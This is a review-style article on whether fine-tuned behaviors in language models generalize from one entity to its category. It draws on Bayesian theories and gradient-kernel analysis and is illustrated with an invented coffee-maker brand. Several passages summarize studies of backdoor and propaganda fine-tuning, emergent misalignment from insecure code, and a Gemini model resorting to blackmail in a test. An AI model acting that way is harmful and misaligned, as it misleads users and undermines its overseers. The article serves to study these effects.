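# Whether Fine-Tuned Behaviors Attach to an Entity or to Its Category

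## What it means for a behavior to attach to an entity or a category

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers usually train one in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to give it a particular behavior. Those examples often concern one named thing, such as a politician, a product or a phrase. That thing is an *entity*, and any class it belongs to, narrow or broad, is a *category*. After fine-tuning, the behavior may stay limited to the entity, extend to other members of the category, or appear in everything the model writes. Whether developers want it to spread depends on their goal. If they train a model to refuse questions about one poison, they hope it will also refuse questions about others, but when they correct one false fact, they don't want to change related facts.

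Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a chat model on 500 questions about Tarrow, a fictional brand of coffee maker, each paired with a disparaging answer. Some answers claim that the carafe leaks or the coffee tastes of plastic, and others advise buyers to look elsewhere. The model now criticizes Tarrow whenever a user asks about it. To find out what the behavior has attached to, the trainer can ask questions that are less and less like the training examples and count the negative answers at each step.

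| Step | Example of a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the training questions | "Would you buy a Tarrow?", where training had "Is a Tarrow any good?" |
| Other names for the brand | A question about the "T2 Brewmaster", Tarrow's best-known model |
| New tasks involving the brand | "Write a wedding gift list that includes a Tarrow" |
| Rival coffee makers | "Is an Osterby any good?" |
| Kitchen appliances | "Which toaster should I get?" |
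| Companies in general | "What do you know about this airline?" |
| Unrelated chat | "Help me plan a birthday party" |

The top three steps all concern Tarrow. If the behavior fails at these steps, it has attached to something narrower than the entity, perhaps the string of letters "Tarrow" or the wording of the questions. The steps that concern the category itself begin with Osterby, a *sibling*, which is an entity in the same category as Tarrow but absent from the training data.

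*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) trained three models that read both images and text to be negative about one company at a time (Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok or Volkswagen). In one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, negative answers about the target company rose from 7% to 85% on average, while negative answers about the other four went from 7% to 6%. This is clear evidence that the behavior did not spread to companies in general in that model. *VISTA* did not test whether it spread within a narrower category, such as from Starbucks to another coffee chain or from Boeing to another planemaker.

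### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behavior comes from its weights, billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word. Each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the answer in an example more probable. The model uses the same weights for Tarrow, Osterby and birthday parties, so training it on Tarrow can change its behavior on anything else that depends on those weights. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, uses the term *fine-tuning spillover* for unanticipated global change after a local edit. The paper proves, for a simplified form of training on few examples, that keeping the weight changes small is not enough to prevent spillover.

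One way to make the change is supervised fine-tuning, in which trainers supply prompts with the desired outputs, as with the 500 questions and unkind answers. Many experiments save computing power with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to the weight matrices. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

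Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on articles instead of questions and answers. The trainer of the Tarrow model would generate consumer reports, news stories and recall notices, all written on the assumption that the carafe leaks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document, comes up with ideas for each type, writes full drafts, and critiques and revises them. They train on 40,000 of these documents, each with a tag in front, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the implanted fact too often in answer to unrelated questions. The Tarrow model would similarly mention the carafe in the birthday plans.

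In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a judge or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The choice of training method can affect where a behavior spreads. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits, such as spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time and measured the effect on the others. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 between different models, but they correlated at only 0.42 with the side effects of reinforcement learning in the same model. They ran each combination once, so some of that gap may be noise.

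### Binding level and the spillover ratio

The *binding level* of a behavior is the broadest class of inputs on which it reliably appears. The *spillover ratio* compares the change on an untrained input with the change on the trained entity:

spillover ratio = (rate after − rate before, untrained input) ÷ (rate after − rate before, trained entity)

Suppose negative answers about Tarrow rise from 2% to 82%, and negative answers about Osterby rise from 2% to 34%. These are increases of 80 and 32 percentage points, so Osterby's ratio is 32 ÷ 80 = 0.4. If negative answers about toasters rise from 2% to 10%, their ratio is 8 ÷ 80 = 0.1.

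The binding level of this model depends on what counts as "reliably". The behavior binds to the brand if the cut-off is half of all answers, but to coffee makers if it is 30%. The ratio needs no cut-off, but it depends on the scale. Hunter and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of a rate divided by one minus that rate, because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. On that scale, the invented figures for Osterby give a ratio of about 0.6. Their median, 0.27, divides the average size of the change in untrained traits by the change in the trained one, so it should not be compared with a figure in percentage points. The ratio is also unreliable when training barely worked, because the denominator is then close to zero. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs for this reason.

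### Three kinds of spread

A claim that a behavior "generalizes" can mean at least three different things, and the studies on this subject measure different ones.

A change can spread across facts about the same entity. Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They then asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The subject stays the same, and the test is whether the model uses the new fact when drawing conclusions that depend on it. The equivalent for Tarrow would be to teach a model only that the carafe leaks and then ask it how many customers return the machine.

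A behavior spreads across entities when it extends from Tarrow to Osterby. The words "entity" and "category" describe this kind of spread most directly, and a model can do well on the bakery questions without showing any of it.

A behavior spreads across contexts if it persists when the question stays the same but its surroundings change. The change is most often to the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviors, one of which was to work the word "goblin" into every answer. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts and measured *narrowness* as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. The goblin behavior appeared widely under other prompts when models learned it under "You are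 a helpful assistant", but it was largely confined to the training prompt when they learned it under some other prompts. Spread across contexts does not require spread to other entities, since a model trained to write negatively about Tarrow could do so under every system prompt without writing negatively about Osterby.

*Inheritance* passes a property from a category down to its members. As *LECAT* (2026) points out, the Louvre's opening date is an isolated fact, but knowing that the Louvre is a museum lets us guess many other things about it. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) cites an older finding that people extend a new property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, though they agree that both are birds, and reports that similarity also influences language models' inferences.

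*Induction* is inference from one member of a category up to the whole category or across to its other members, and the Tarrow experiment tests it. In the classic account, *Category-based induction* (Osherson and colleagues, 1990), an inference from one kind to another is stronger when the two are alike. It is also stronger when the known kind resembles the members of the smallest category that contains both. So a complaint about an ordinary drip machine should generalize to other drip machines better than a complaint about some odd device would.

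In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested language models for induction using eight invented entities arranged in a family tree of shared properties. During continued pretraining, they stated a new property of only one entity, then measured how probable the model found that property for the entity's closest sibling. The property transferred more strongly to the sibling than comparable properties did from entities outside its category. This advantage disappeared when they removed the shared properties from the training text. The names and sentence patterns were the same kind as before, so the transfer depended on the category the model had learned from overlapping facts.

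### Why the training examples leave the answer open

Five hundred unkind answers about Tarrow fit the rules "disparage this brand", "disparage coffee makers" and "be negative" equally well. All three rules produce the same answers to the training questions, so they reach the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only on prompts outside the training set.

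The trainer can rule out some of these rules with *contrast examples*, which resemble the training examples but lack the target and show normal behavior. According to *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, adding data that better specify the intended generalization is a standard approach. Fair-minded answers about Osterby would count against "disparage coffee makers", while friendly answers about the weather would count only against "be negative". Liao and colleagues included 100 balanced answers on unrelated topics for each target company, so their training data contained evidence against the broadest rule. We therefore cannot tell from their low figures for other companies what the hostile examples would have done alone.

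When several rules fit the fine-tuning examples equally well, something other than the examples must determine which one the model learns. An ideal statistical learner might favor the narrowest rule that fits, a tendency known as the size principle. What a network learns also depends on the weights it has after pretraining, which can vary by chance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. All the models were then fine-tuned to compute angles between cities, using examples that never mixed the Americas with the rest of the world. The typical model reached 89% accuracy on new problems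 of the same kind. On problems that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% in the worst model to 50% in the best. Toy models doing geometry are quite different from models expressing opinions about brands, but the result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning data alone determine how broadly a behavior generalizes.

### What a sound test needs

To tell whether a trained behavior has spread to other entities, one needs its rate before training as well as after. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to be negative about Joe Biden and then tested it on nine other people. Negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, while those about Donald Trump rose only from 35.5% to 36.0%, so the high rate for Trump after training is not evidence of heavy spillover.

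A change from baseline may have little to do with the content of the training examples, because fine-tuning shifts models in some ways whatever the target. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. A second training run with neutral answers about the same subject helps to separate drift from the effect of the content. Liao and colleagues did this and found that negative answers about the target companies rose from 8.9% to 12.7% after neutral training, compared with 72.3% after hostile training.

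The test should also include other members of the category that vary in their similarity to the target. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained four models against one public figure and compared the results with answers on assorted control topics. In the most affected model, 88% of answers about the figure were negative, while 71% of the control answers were positive, so the model had not become negative about everything. But the controls included no other celebrities, so the comparison cannot show whether the model was hostile to this one or to celebrities in general. Three years before *VISTA*, Yan and colleagues used a better design for this purpose, ranking their nine comparison people by similarity to Biden. The measured effect rose by 1.5 points for Kamala Harris, the most similar, a spillover ratio of 0.03.

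Measuring differences that small requires several random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five models for each combination of base model and data, identical except for the seed. In the most extreme case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the variation between training runs at roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report as their error bar. A five-point change for Osterby in a single run may therefore be due to chance. Repeating only the fine-tuning can still understate the uncertainty, since Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Most laboratories can't afford to repeat pretraining, but they can try more than one base model.

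The last requirement, probably the easiest to overlook, is to test both in the format of the training data and outside it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary chat and insecure computer code. Training on insecure code can cause harmful answers on topics far from programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were harmful. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding examples, the rate was 22.3% for a model whose training mix was one-fifth insecure code.

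The same thing could happen with coffee makers. Suppose all 500 training questions asked for a review with a star rating, and that before training 2% of answers were negative for each brand in every format. After training, 82% of answers about Tarrow and 34% of answers about Osterby are negative in that format, so Osterby's increase is 0.4 times Tarrow's. In free conversation the rates are 42% and 4%, and Osterby's increase is only 0.05 times Tarrow's. A trainer who tested only in conversation would conclude that the disparagement had stayed with Tarrow, even though about a third of the people who asked for a star rating of an Osterby got a negative review.

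## Predictions from Bayesian theories of generalization

Anyone learning a word faces the same problem as the Tarrow model. If an adult points at a Dalmatian and says "dog", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals in general. Psychologists developed Bayesian theories of generalization to explain how people learn in such cases. These theories describe a learner who considers all the hypotheses and gives each a probability based on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the examples. Applied to fine-tuning in the simplest way, they predict that a behavior will stay with the entity when the examples are numerous and all alike, but this prediction is often wrong.

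### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, apply the idea to words for categories that nest inside one another. Let X stand for n examples of a new word, and h for a hypothesis about which things the word covers. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h once the learner has seen the examples:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ P(X)

P(h) is the *prior*, the plausibility of hypothesis h before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these examples if h is true. P(X) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

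The likelihood depends on where the examples came from. Suppose a speaker picks them at random from the things the word covers. Each member of a category of 100 then has a 1 in 100 chance of coming up each time, which leads to the *size principle*:

P(X | h) = (1 ÷ size of h)^n

If any example falls outside a category, the likelihood of the examples under that category is zero. When two categories both contain all the examples, the smaller one makes them more probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

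Suppose a learner hears the invented word "fep" and thinks it might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. The learner knows of 20 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 500 animals. Because the learner expects new words to name familiar, middle-sized categories, they give "dog" the highest prior.

| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After three different breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
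| Dalmatian | 20 | 0.1 | 40% | 95% | 0% |
| Dog | 100 | 0.7 | 56% | 5% | over 99% |
| Animal | 500 | 0.2 | 3% | almost 0% | under 1% |

After the learner sees one Dalmatian, prior times likelihood is 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 for "Dalmatian", 0.7 ÷ 100 = 0.007 for "dog" and 0.2 ÷ 500 = 0.0004 for "animal". Dividing each by their sum, 0.0124, gives the percentages in the table. After three Dalmatians, the learner divides the same priors by 20³, 100³ and 500³, which makes "Dalmatian" by far the most probable.

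The second and third Dalmatians rule out no meaning of "fep" that the first didn't. But if "fep" meant dog, three dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only once in 125 tries, which Xu and Tenenbaum call a *suspicious coincidence*. A Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier would rule out "Dalmatian" as the meaning.

To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include poodles. The total is 60% after one Dalmatian example and 5% after three. If the learner applied the word with these probabilities, and had never called anything a fep before the lesson, the spillover ratio from Dalmatians to poodles would fall from 0.6 to 0.05.

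Bayesian generalization requires a prior that favors some categories over others. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who found every possible set of objects equally plausible would always prefer the set containing just the examples, and so would never generalize. For a language model, the obvious source of such a prior is pretraining.

Bayesian theories easily account for negative examples. If someone says that a certain Labrador is not a fep, the likelihood of the meanings "dog" and "animal" drops to zero, and one Dalmatian labeled a fep is then enough to establish the narrow meaning, "Dalmatian". Contrast examples in fine-tuning likewise rule out broader categories.

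### How people generalize from one example and from three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the theory on 22 students, who helped a puppet that spoke a foreign language pick out the objects it wanted. The students saw one or three photographs labeled with a new word, then chose other things the word applied to from a set of 24 pictures. When a Dalmatian was labeled "fep", the set contained two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Matching trials used peppers and trucks, and the figures below are averages over all three domains.

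| Examples shown | Chose other dogs | Chose other animals |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% |

The drop from 76% to 16% is the suspicious coincidence effect. A Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' averages. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers multiplied the prior for words like "dog" by ten.

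In an experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, the researchers also tested whether repetition alone could produce the effect. Children who saw one object labeled three times extended the word to the wider category 40% of the time. Children who saw three similar objects labeled once each did so 6% of the time. The children apparently counted objects rather than labels, so they learned little about how broadly the word applied from hearing it again for the same object.

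How the examples were chosen mattered too. In a related study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, the experimenter labeled one object and then asked the learner to find two more to earn a sticker. Learners picked similar objects. Their three examples were essentially the same as those given to learners whose teacher had picked all three, but they generalized the word to the wider category. The theory predicts this because objects that a learner picks for their similarity are not a random sample of what the word covers. Without the size principle, every hypothesis that fits has a likelihood of 1, so the probabilities in the fep example would stay at 10%, 70% and 20% however many Dalmatians appeared.

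The effect may also depend on timing, which the theory does not predict. When Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson (2011) presented the three examples one after another instead of together, people generalized to the wider category *more* than after a single example. *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson, 2016) reproduces both patterns with a model that forgets fine details, such as the breed, faster than general ones and gives less weight to repeated pairings of a word and a feature. *Learning words in space and time* accounts for both patterns with a simulated neural field.

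The reversal is in some doubt. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) tested 511 people online and found the original narrowing whether the examples appeared one at a time or all at once. They also found it when the three examples were identical, which complicates the conclusion about repetition drawn from the children's results.

A fine-tuned behavior is arguably more like a property of things than a word for them, and the evidence for the size principle is weaker for properties than for words. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the principle more often when he made the random sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

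### Suspicious coincidences in prompts

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave language models a version of this test. They told a model that a computer program had produced some numbers, such as 16, 32 and 2, and asked whether the program would also produce another given number. The numbers on the list could be powers of two, of which there are seven up to 100, or just even numbers, of which there are 50. A second game used cities such as Frankfurt and Marseille, which are both in Europe and, more broadly, in the northern hemisphere. They measured whether a model's answers moved closer to the smallest fitting category as the list got longer.

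When asked a plain question, the five models mostly showed no such trend. They said yes far too often. Llama-3-8B, for example, said yes to 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people. Lack of knowledge does not explain this, at least for GPT-4o, which scored 0.98 out of 1 on direct questions about the properties of numbers but still improved only marginally with longer lists. When the prompt spelled out the properties of each number, GPT-4o behaved much like the human participants. Prompting it to write out its reasoning, after two worked examples, had a similar effect. The weaker models benefited less consistently.

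All five models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may not need the hints. More importantly for fine-tuning, the experiment changed only the prompt, not the weights. A model can combine the examples in a prompt while it computes an answer, whereas fine-tuning incorporates them through many small weight changes. A model might therefore respond to a suspicious coincidence in its prompt but still overgeneralize when trained on the same examples, or the reverse.

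### Fine-tuning as the selection of a character

To apply the theory to fine-tuning, we replace the categories with hypotheses about what produced the training answers. These could be rules, such as "disparage coffee makers", or characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic develop the second idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict the next line of a speech or a forum thread, a model has to represent the writer, so pretraining gives it a large repertoire of *personas*. On this view, later training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, who answers the user. Training on a question and its answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question.

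A stricter version of the idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. The pretrained model implicitly represents many hypotheses about who is speaking, and each training example adds weight to the hypotheses under which its answer was probable. Five hundred unkind answers about Tarrow might come from a customer with a grudge against the brand, a coffee enthusiast who dislikes all home machines, or someone who is negative about everything. How broadly the trained behavior generalizes then depends on which of these hypotheses gains the most weight.

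The best evidence for this account comes from changing the training prompts while keeping the answers the same. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, emergent misalignment does not appear. The account explains this well because it focuses on what the answers imply about the speaker, and someone who writes insecure code on request is merely following instructions.

Marks and colleagues do not think the strict version fully holds. They cite evidence that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles acquire abilities they did not have before, which selection alone would not produce. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user flips a coin, then asks a harmless probability question if it lands heads or asks for help poisoning a water supply if it lands tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across variants of the test, its pretrained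 version typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, which a theory about the Assistant's character alone would not predict.

### Why broad spread is a problem for the theory

Suppose Tarrow is one of five equally popular brands of coffee maker. If the training examples were a random sample of hostile remarks about coffee makers, the chance that the first ten would all concern Tarrow is about one in ten million. For 500 examples, the chance is one in a number with 350 digits. The size principle therefore favors "disparage Tarrow" over "disparage coffee makers" by a margin that no sensible prior could overcome. Some results fit this prediction, such as the tiny spillover from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris that Yan and colleagues measured. But thousands of examples of insecure code can still produce emergent misalignment, and *Persona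 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under diverse training conditions, including reinforcement learning.

One reply is that the prior for broad, familiar characters outweighs the data. Generally careless or malicious people are very common in pretraining text, while people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are rare. Marks and colleagues add that reusing an existing persona is a simple way to fit the training data, and that deep learning probably favors this over building a new one. But if every example counts in full, the arithmetic above suggests that 500 examples would outweigh the prior, so this reply requires a reason to treat them as much weaker evidence than the size principle implies.

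In supervised fine-tuning, trainers usually choose the questions themselves and score the model only on its answers. The rule "disparage coffee makers" therefore incurs no penalty for covering Osterby questions that never came up. This resembles the sticker experiment, where the learner chose the objects and the size principle did not apply. Xu and Tenenbaum argued that, for neural networks in general, standard training by error correction depends on which features occur together with which outputs. Since every Dalmatian is a dog, they reasoned, a network has no statistical reason to prefer the narrower feature. If that is right for language models, the choice between rules that fit equally well depends on the prior, and more examples of the same kind do not help.

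Another reason is that the examples are not independent. A trainer who picks Tarrow once and writes 500 questions about it has arguably sampled one brand, much as the experimenter who labeled the same object three times had sampled one object. But the result with identical examples in Goldberg and colleagues is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument.

Even so, a broad character has to fit the training answers almost as well as a narrow one. Suppose a customer with a grudge would answer a Tarrow question with hostility 95% of the time, and a generally sour person would do so 90% of the time. Over 500 independent hostile answers, that small difference favors the grudge by a factor of about 550 billion. So the reply works best for characters who would give the training answers nearly every time.

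### How to test for a strong prior

The theory can accommodate any result if the only evidence for a strong prior is the broad spread it is supposed to explain, so researchers would need to measure the prior before fine-tuning. They could sample from the pretrained model to see how readily it adopts each character, then prompt it with a description of each character and measure how probable the training answers become. Together, these measurements should predict which behaviors will spread, and how far, in models that nobody has fine-tuned yet.

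A more direct test would change the prior while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining text made the final assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. This is good evidence that pretraining influences the assistant's character, but it does not show whether narrow fine-tuning generalizes more broadly when the character is more familiar.

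Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* provides a useful template for such experiments. The team studied why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove a trait, and one of its seven hypotheses was that pretraining had already determined the outcome. It fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the answers. When the answers came from another Gemini model, the fine-tuned model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared when the answers came from other companies' models or from the original dataset. Pretraining alone therefore did not determine either trait. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on the source of the answers.

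The team then tested small subsets of the data, such as the 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A Bayesian account can explain the difference, since deletion adds no contrary evidence and the remaining Gemini answers still support the same character, whereas replacement adds evidence against that character. Google DeepMind considers its results only mild evidence for such explanations, because the remaining data may have contained weaker forms of the trait. The three traits also behaved too differently for a single "Gemini" character to account for all of them.

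The size principle's most distinctive prediction concerns the number of entities in the training data, which none of these experiments varied. A trainer could fine-tune one model on 500 hostile answers about a single brand of espresso machine and another on 500 spread over three brands, then ask both models about other espresso machines and about drip machines. According to the size principle, seeing three espresso brands would be a suspicious coincidence if the target were coffee makers in general. The ratio of hostility toward drip machines to hostility toward other espresso machines should therefore be lower after training on three brands than after training on one. If the size principle does not apply to fine-tuning, the extra brands should not reduce that ratio.

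## Predictions from shared representations and gradient updates

A second family of theories starts from the fact that fine-tuning changes weights that all prompts share, without explicitly comparing hypotheses. These theories predict that hostility toward Tarrow will spread to Osterby to the extent that the model uses its weights in the same way for both brands.

### The effect of one training step on another prompt

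Let f(x) be a number that the model computes for prompt x, such as its score for a negative answer. The *gradient* of f(x), written ∇f(x), is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast f(x) rises as that weight increases. If training minimizes half the squared error, one step on x changes the list of weights θ by

Δθ = η × (y − f(x)) × ∇f(x)

Here y is the target for x, so y − f(x) is the remaining error, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The output for a different prompt x′ then changes by approximately

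Δf(x′) ≈ η × (y − f(x)) × K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. K, called the *neural tangent kernel*, is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on separate weights. It can also be negative, and then raising the output for x lowers the output for x′.

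Setting x′ = x gives the change on the trained prompt. For one small step, the spillover ratio is therefore K(x′, x) ÷ K(x, x). The learning rate cancels, so a smaller step shrinks both changes without affecting the ratio.

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which makes the formula longer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used a formula of this kind to study how training on one answer affects others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives it as

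Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log probabilities of the tokens that could follow x′. G measures the gap between the model's predictions for x and the training answer. K is now a table of inner products because each token has its own score, and A accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares the process to mechanics, with G as the source of a force that A and K shape before it reaches x′.

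This formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because each later token also depends on the answer so far. Even so, it suggests how one kind of hallucination could arise. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that a fine-tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B.

### A linear example

Suppose a model represents each brand of coffee maker as a vector x and computes f(x) = w · x, where w is its vector of weights. The gradient of f(x) with respect to w is x, so K is the inner product of two brand vectors. Each brand vector is the sum of a part shared by all coffee makers, with squared length 0.6, and a part unique to that brand, with squared length 0.4. These parts are all orthogonal, so the inner product of any two is zero. K is therefore 1 for a brand with itself and 0.6 for two different brands.

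The trainer starts with all weights w at zero and sets a target of 1, meaning full hostility, for Tarrow. Many values of w would fit this target, and gradient descent finds the smallest, which is Tarrow's vector. Osterby, which was not in the training data, then gets a response of 0.6.

If the trainer also includes k other brands with a target of 0, the response for an unseen brand becomes 0.24 ÷ (0.4 + 0.24k). If the trainer instead gives n brands a target of 1, the response is 0.6n ÷ (0.4 + 0.6n).

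| Training data | Response for an unseen coffee maker |
|---|---|
| Tarrow at 1 | 0.60 |
| Tarrow at 1, one other brand at 0 | 0.375 |
| Tarrow at 1, five other brands at 0 | 0.15 |
| Tarrow at 1, ten other brands at 0 | 0.086 |
| Three brands at 1 | 0.82 |
| Ten brands at 1 | 0.94 |

The brands with target 0 are contrast examples that force the model to rely less on the common part and more on Tarrow's private part. Adding hostile examples about other brands has the opposite effect, because the common part helps fit all of them while each private part helps fit only one.

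### Where the two accounts disagree

In the linear model, repeating the Tarrow example 500 times leaves Osterby's ratio at 0.6. Once the output for Tarrow reaches 1, the error is zero and further copies change nothing. Varying the questions doesn't change the ratio either, as long as the wording adds its own orthogonal part to each vector. Responses to new questions about both brands get stronger, but in the same proportion. The size principle instead predicts rapid narrowing, as in the "fep" example.

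The accounts also make different predictions for the proposed experiment with espresso machines. Suppose that half of the common part is shared by all coffee makers and the other half only by espresso machines. After training on one espresso brand, the response would be 0.60 for other espresso machines and 0.30 for drip machines. After training on three brands, it would be 0.82 and 0.41. The response for drip machines is half that for other espresso machines in both cases, whereas the size principle predicts that this ratio will fall as espresso brands are added.

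Both accounts predict that contrast examples will narrow the behavior, but they differ on how quickly. For a strict Bayesian learner, one fair-minded answer about Osterby rules out "disparage all coffee makers". In the linear model, one such answer only reduces the response for other brands from 0.60 to 0.375, and further contrast examples keep reducing it.

### Evidence from language models

The formula for Δf(x′) is accurate only for small steps, and gradients can change during training, so a fixed K can describe fine-tuning only if the model stays close enough to its starting point. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that a fixed K often described fine-tuning when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains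 Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that those results include exceptions. They add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and prove a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can then depart from its linear approximation.

According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), K changes as a language model is fine-tuned, but its directional structure stays stable. Training mostly amplifies features the model already had. If that holds generally, gradients measured before fine-tuning should help predict where a behavior will spread. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports some success with a related measure for edited facts.

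Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the role of overlap more directly. They taught a model invented facts that assigned places to countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. They then retested the model on questions it had previously answered correctly. After a million new facts, accuracy on those questions had dropped by 39 percentage points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes, although the model had learned both sets of new facts perfectly.

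They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of the realistic ones with pieces of code. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity here is the cosine between internal vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Drop in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
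| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a model of memory in which each place has an internal vector, or *key*. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan moves toward Greece in proportion to the inner product of the keys for Bergadena and Milan. This rule has the same form as the gradient formula. It correctly predicts the order of the four conditions, but not the size of each drop.

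The experiment is good evidence that overlap in the pretrained model affects which outputs fine-tuning disturbs. However, it measured damage to old knowledge, not the spread of a behavior. The new facts involved many countries, so their effects on Milan partly canceled out. Five hundred hostile answers about Tarrow would all push the model's answers about Osterby in the same direction, so their effects could add up.

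### Why small weight changes can still spill over

Overlapping gradients also explain why small weight changes are not enough to prevent spillover, as Awasthi and colleagues proved. The researchers, who work at Google, New York University and Northwestern University, define spillover as half the average squared change in output over a chosen set of test inputs:

spillover = ½ × average of (f after(x) − f before(x))²

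Their result depends on the *tangent-space overlap*, γ. The gradients of the fine-tuning examples define the directions in which training can move the weights. For a move of length 1 in any of these directions, the typical change in the outputs on the test inputs is at least γ. In the linear example with only Tarrow in the training data, there is one direction, and a move of length 1 changes every sibling's output by 0.6, so γ can be as high as 0.6.

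By the theorem, spillover is at least proportional to γ² times the average squared change on the fine-tuning examples, with a constant that depends on how well-behaved the gradients are. A weaker edit changes the weights less, but any edit that fits the examples has to move them some distance along directions that also affect the test inputs.

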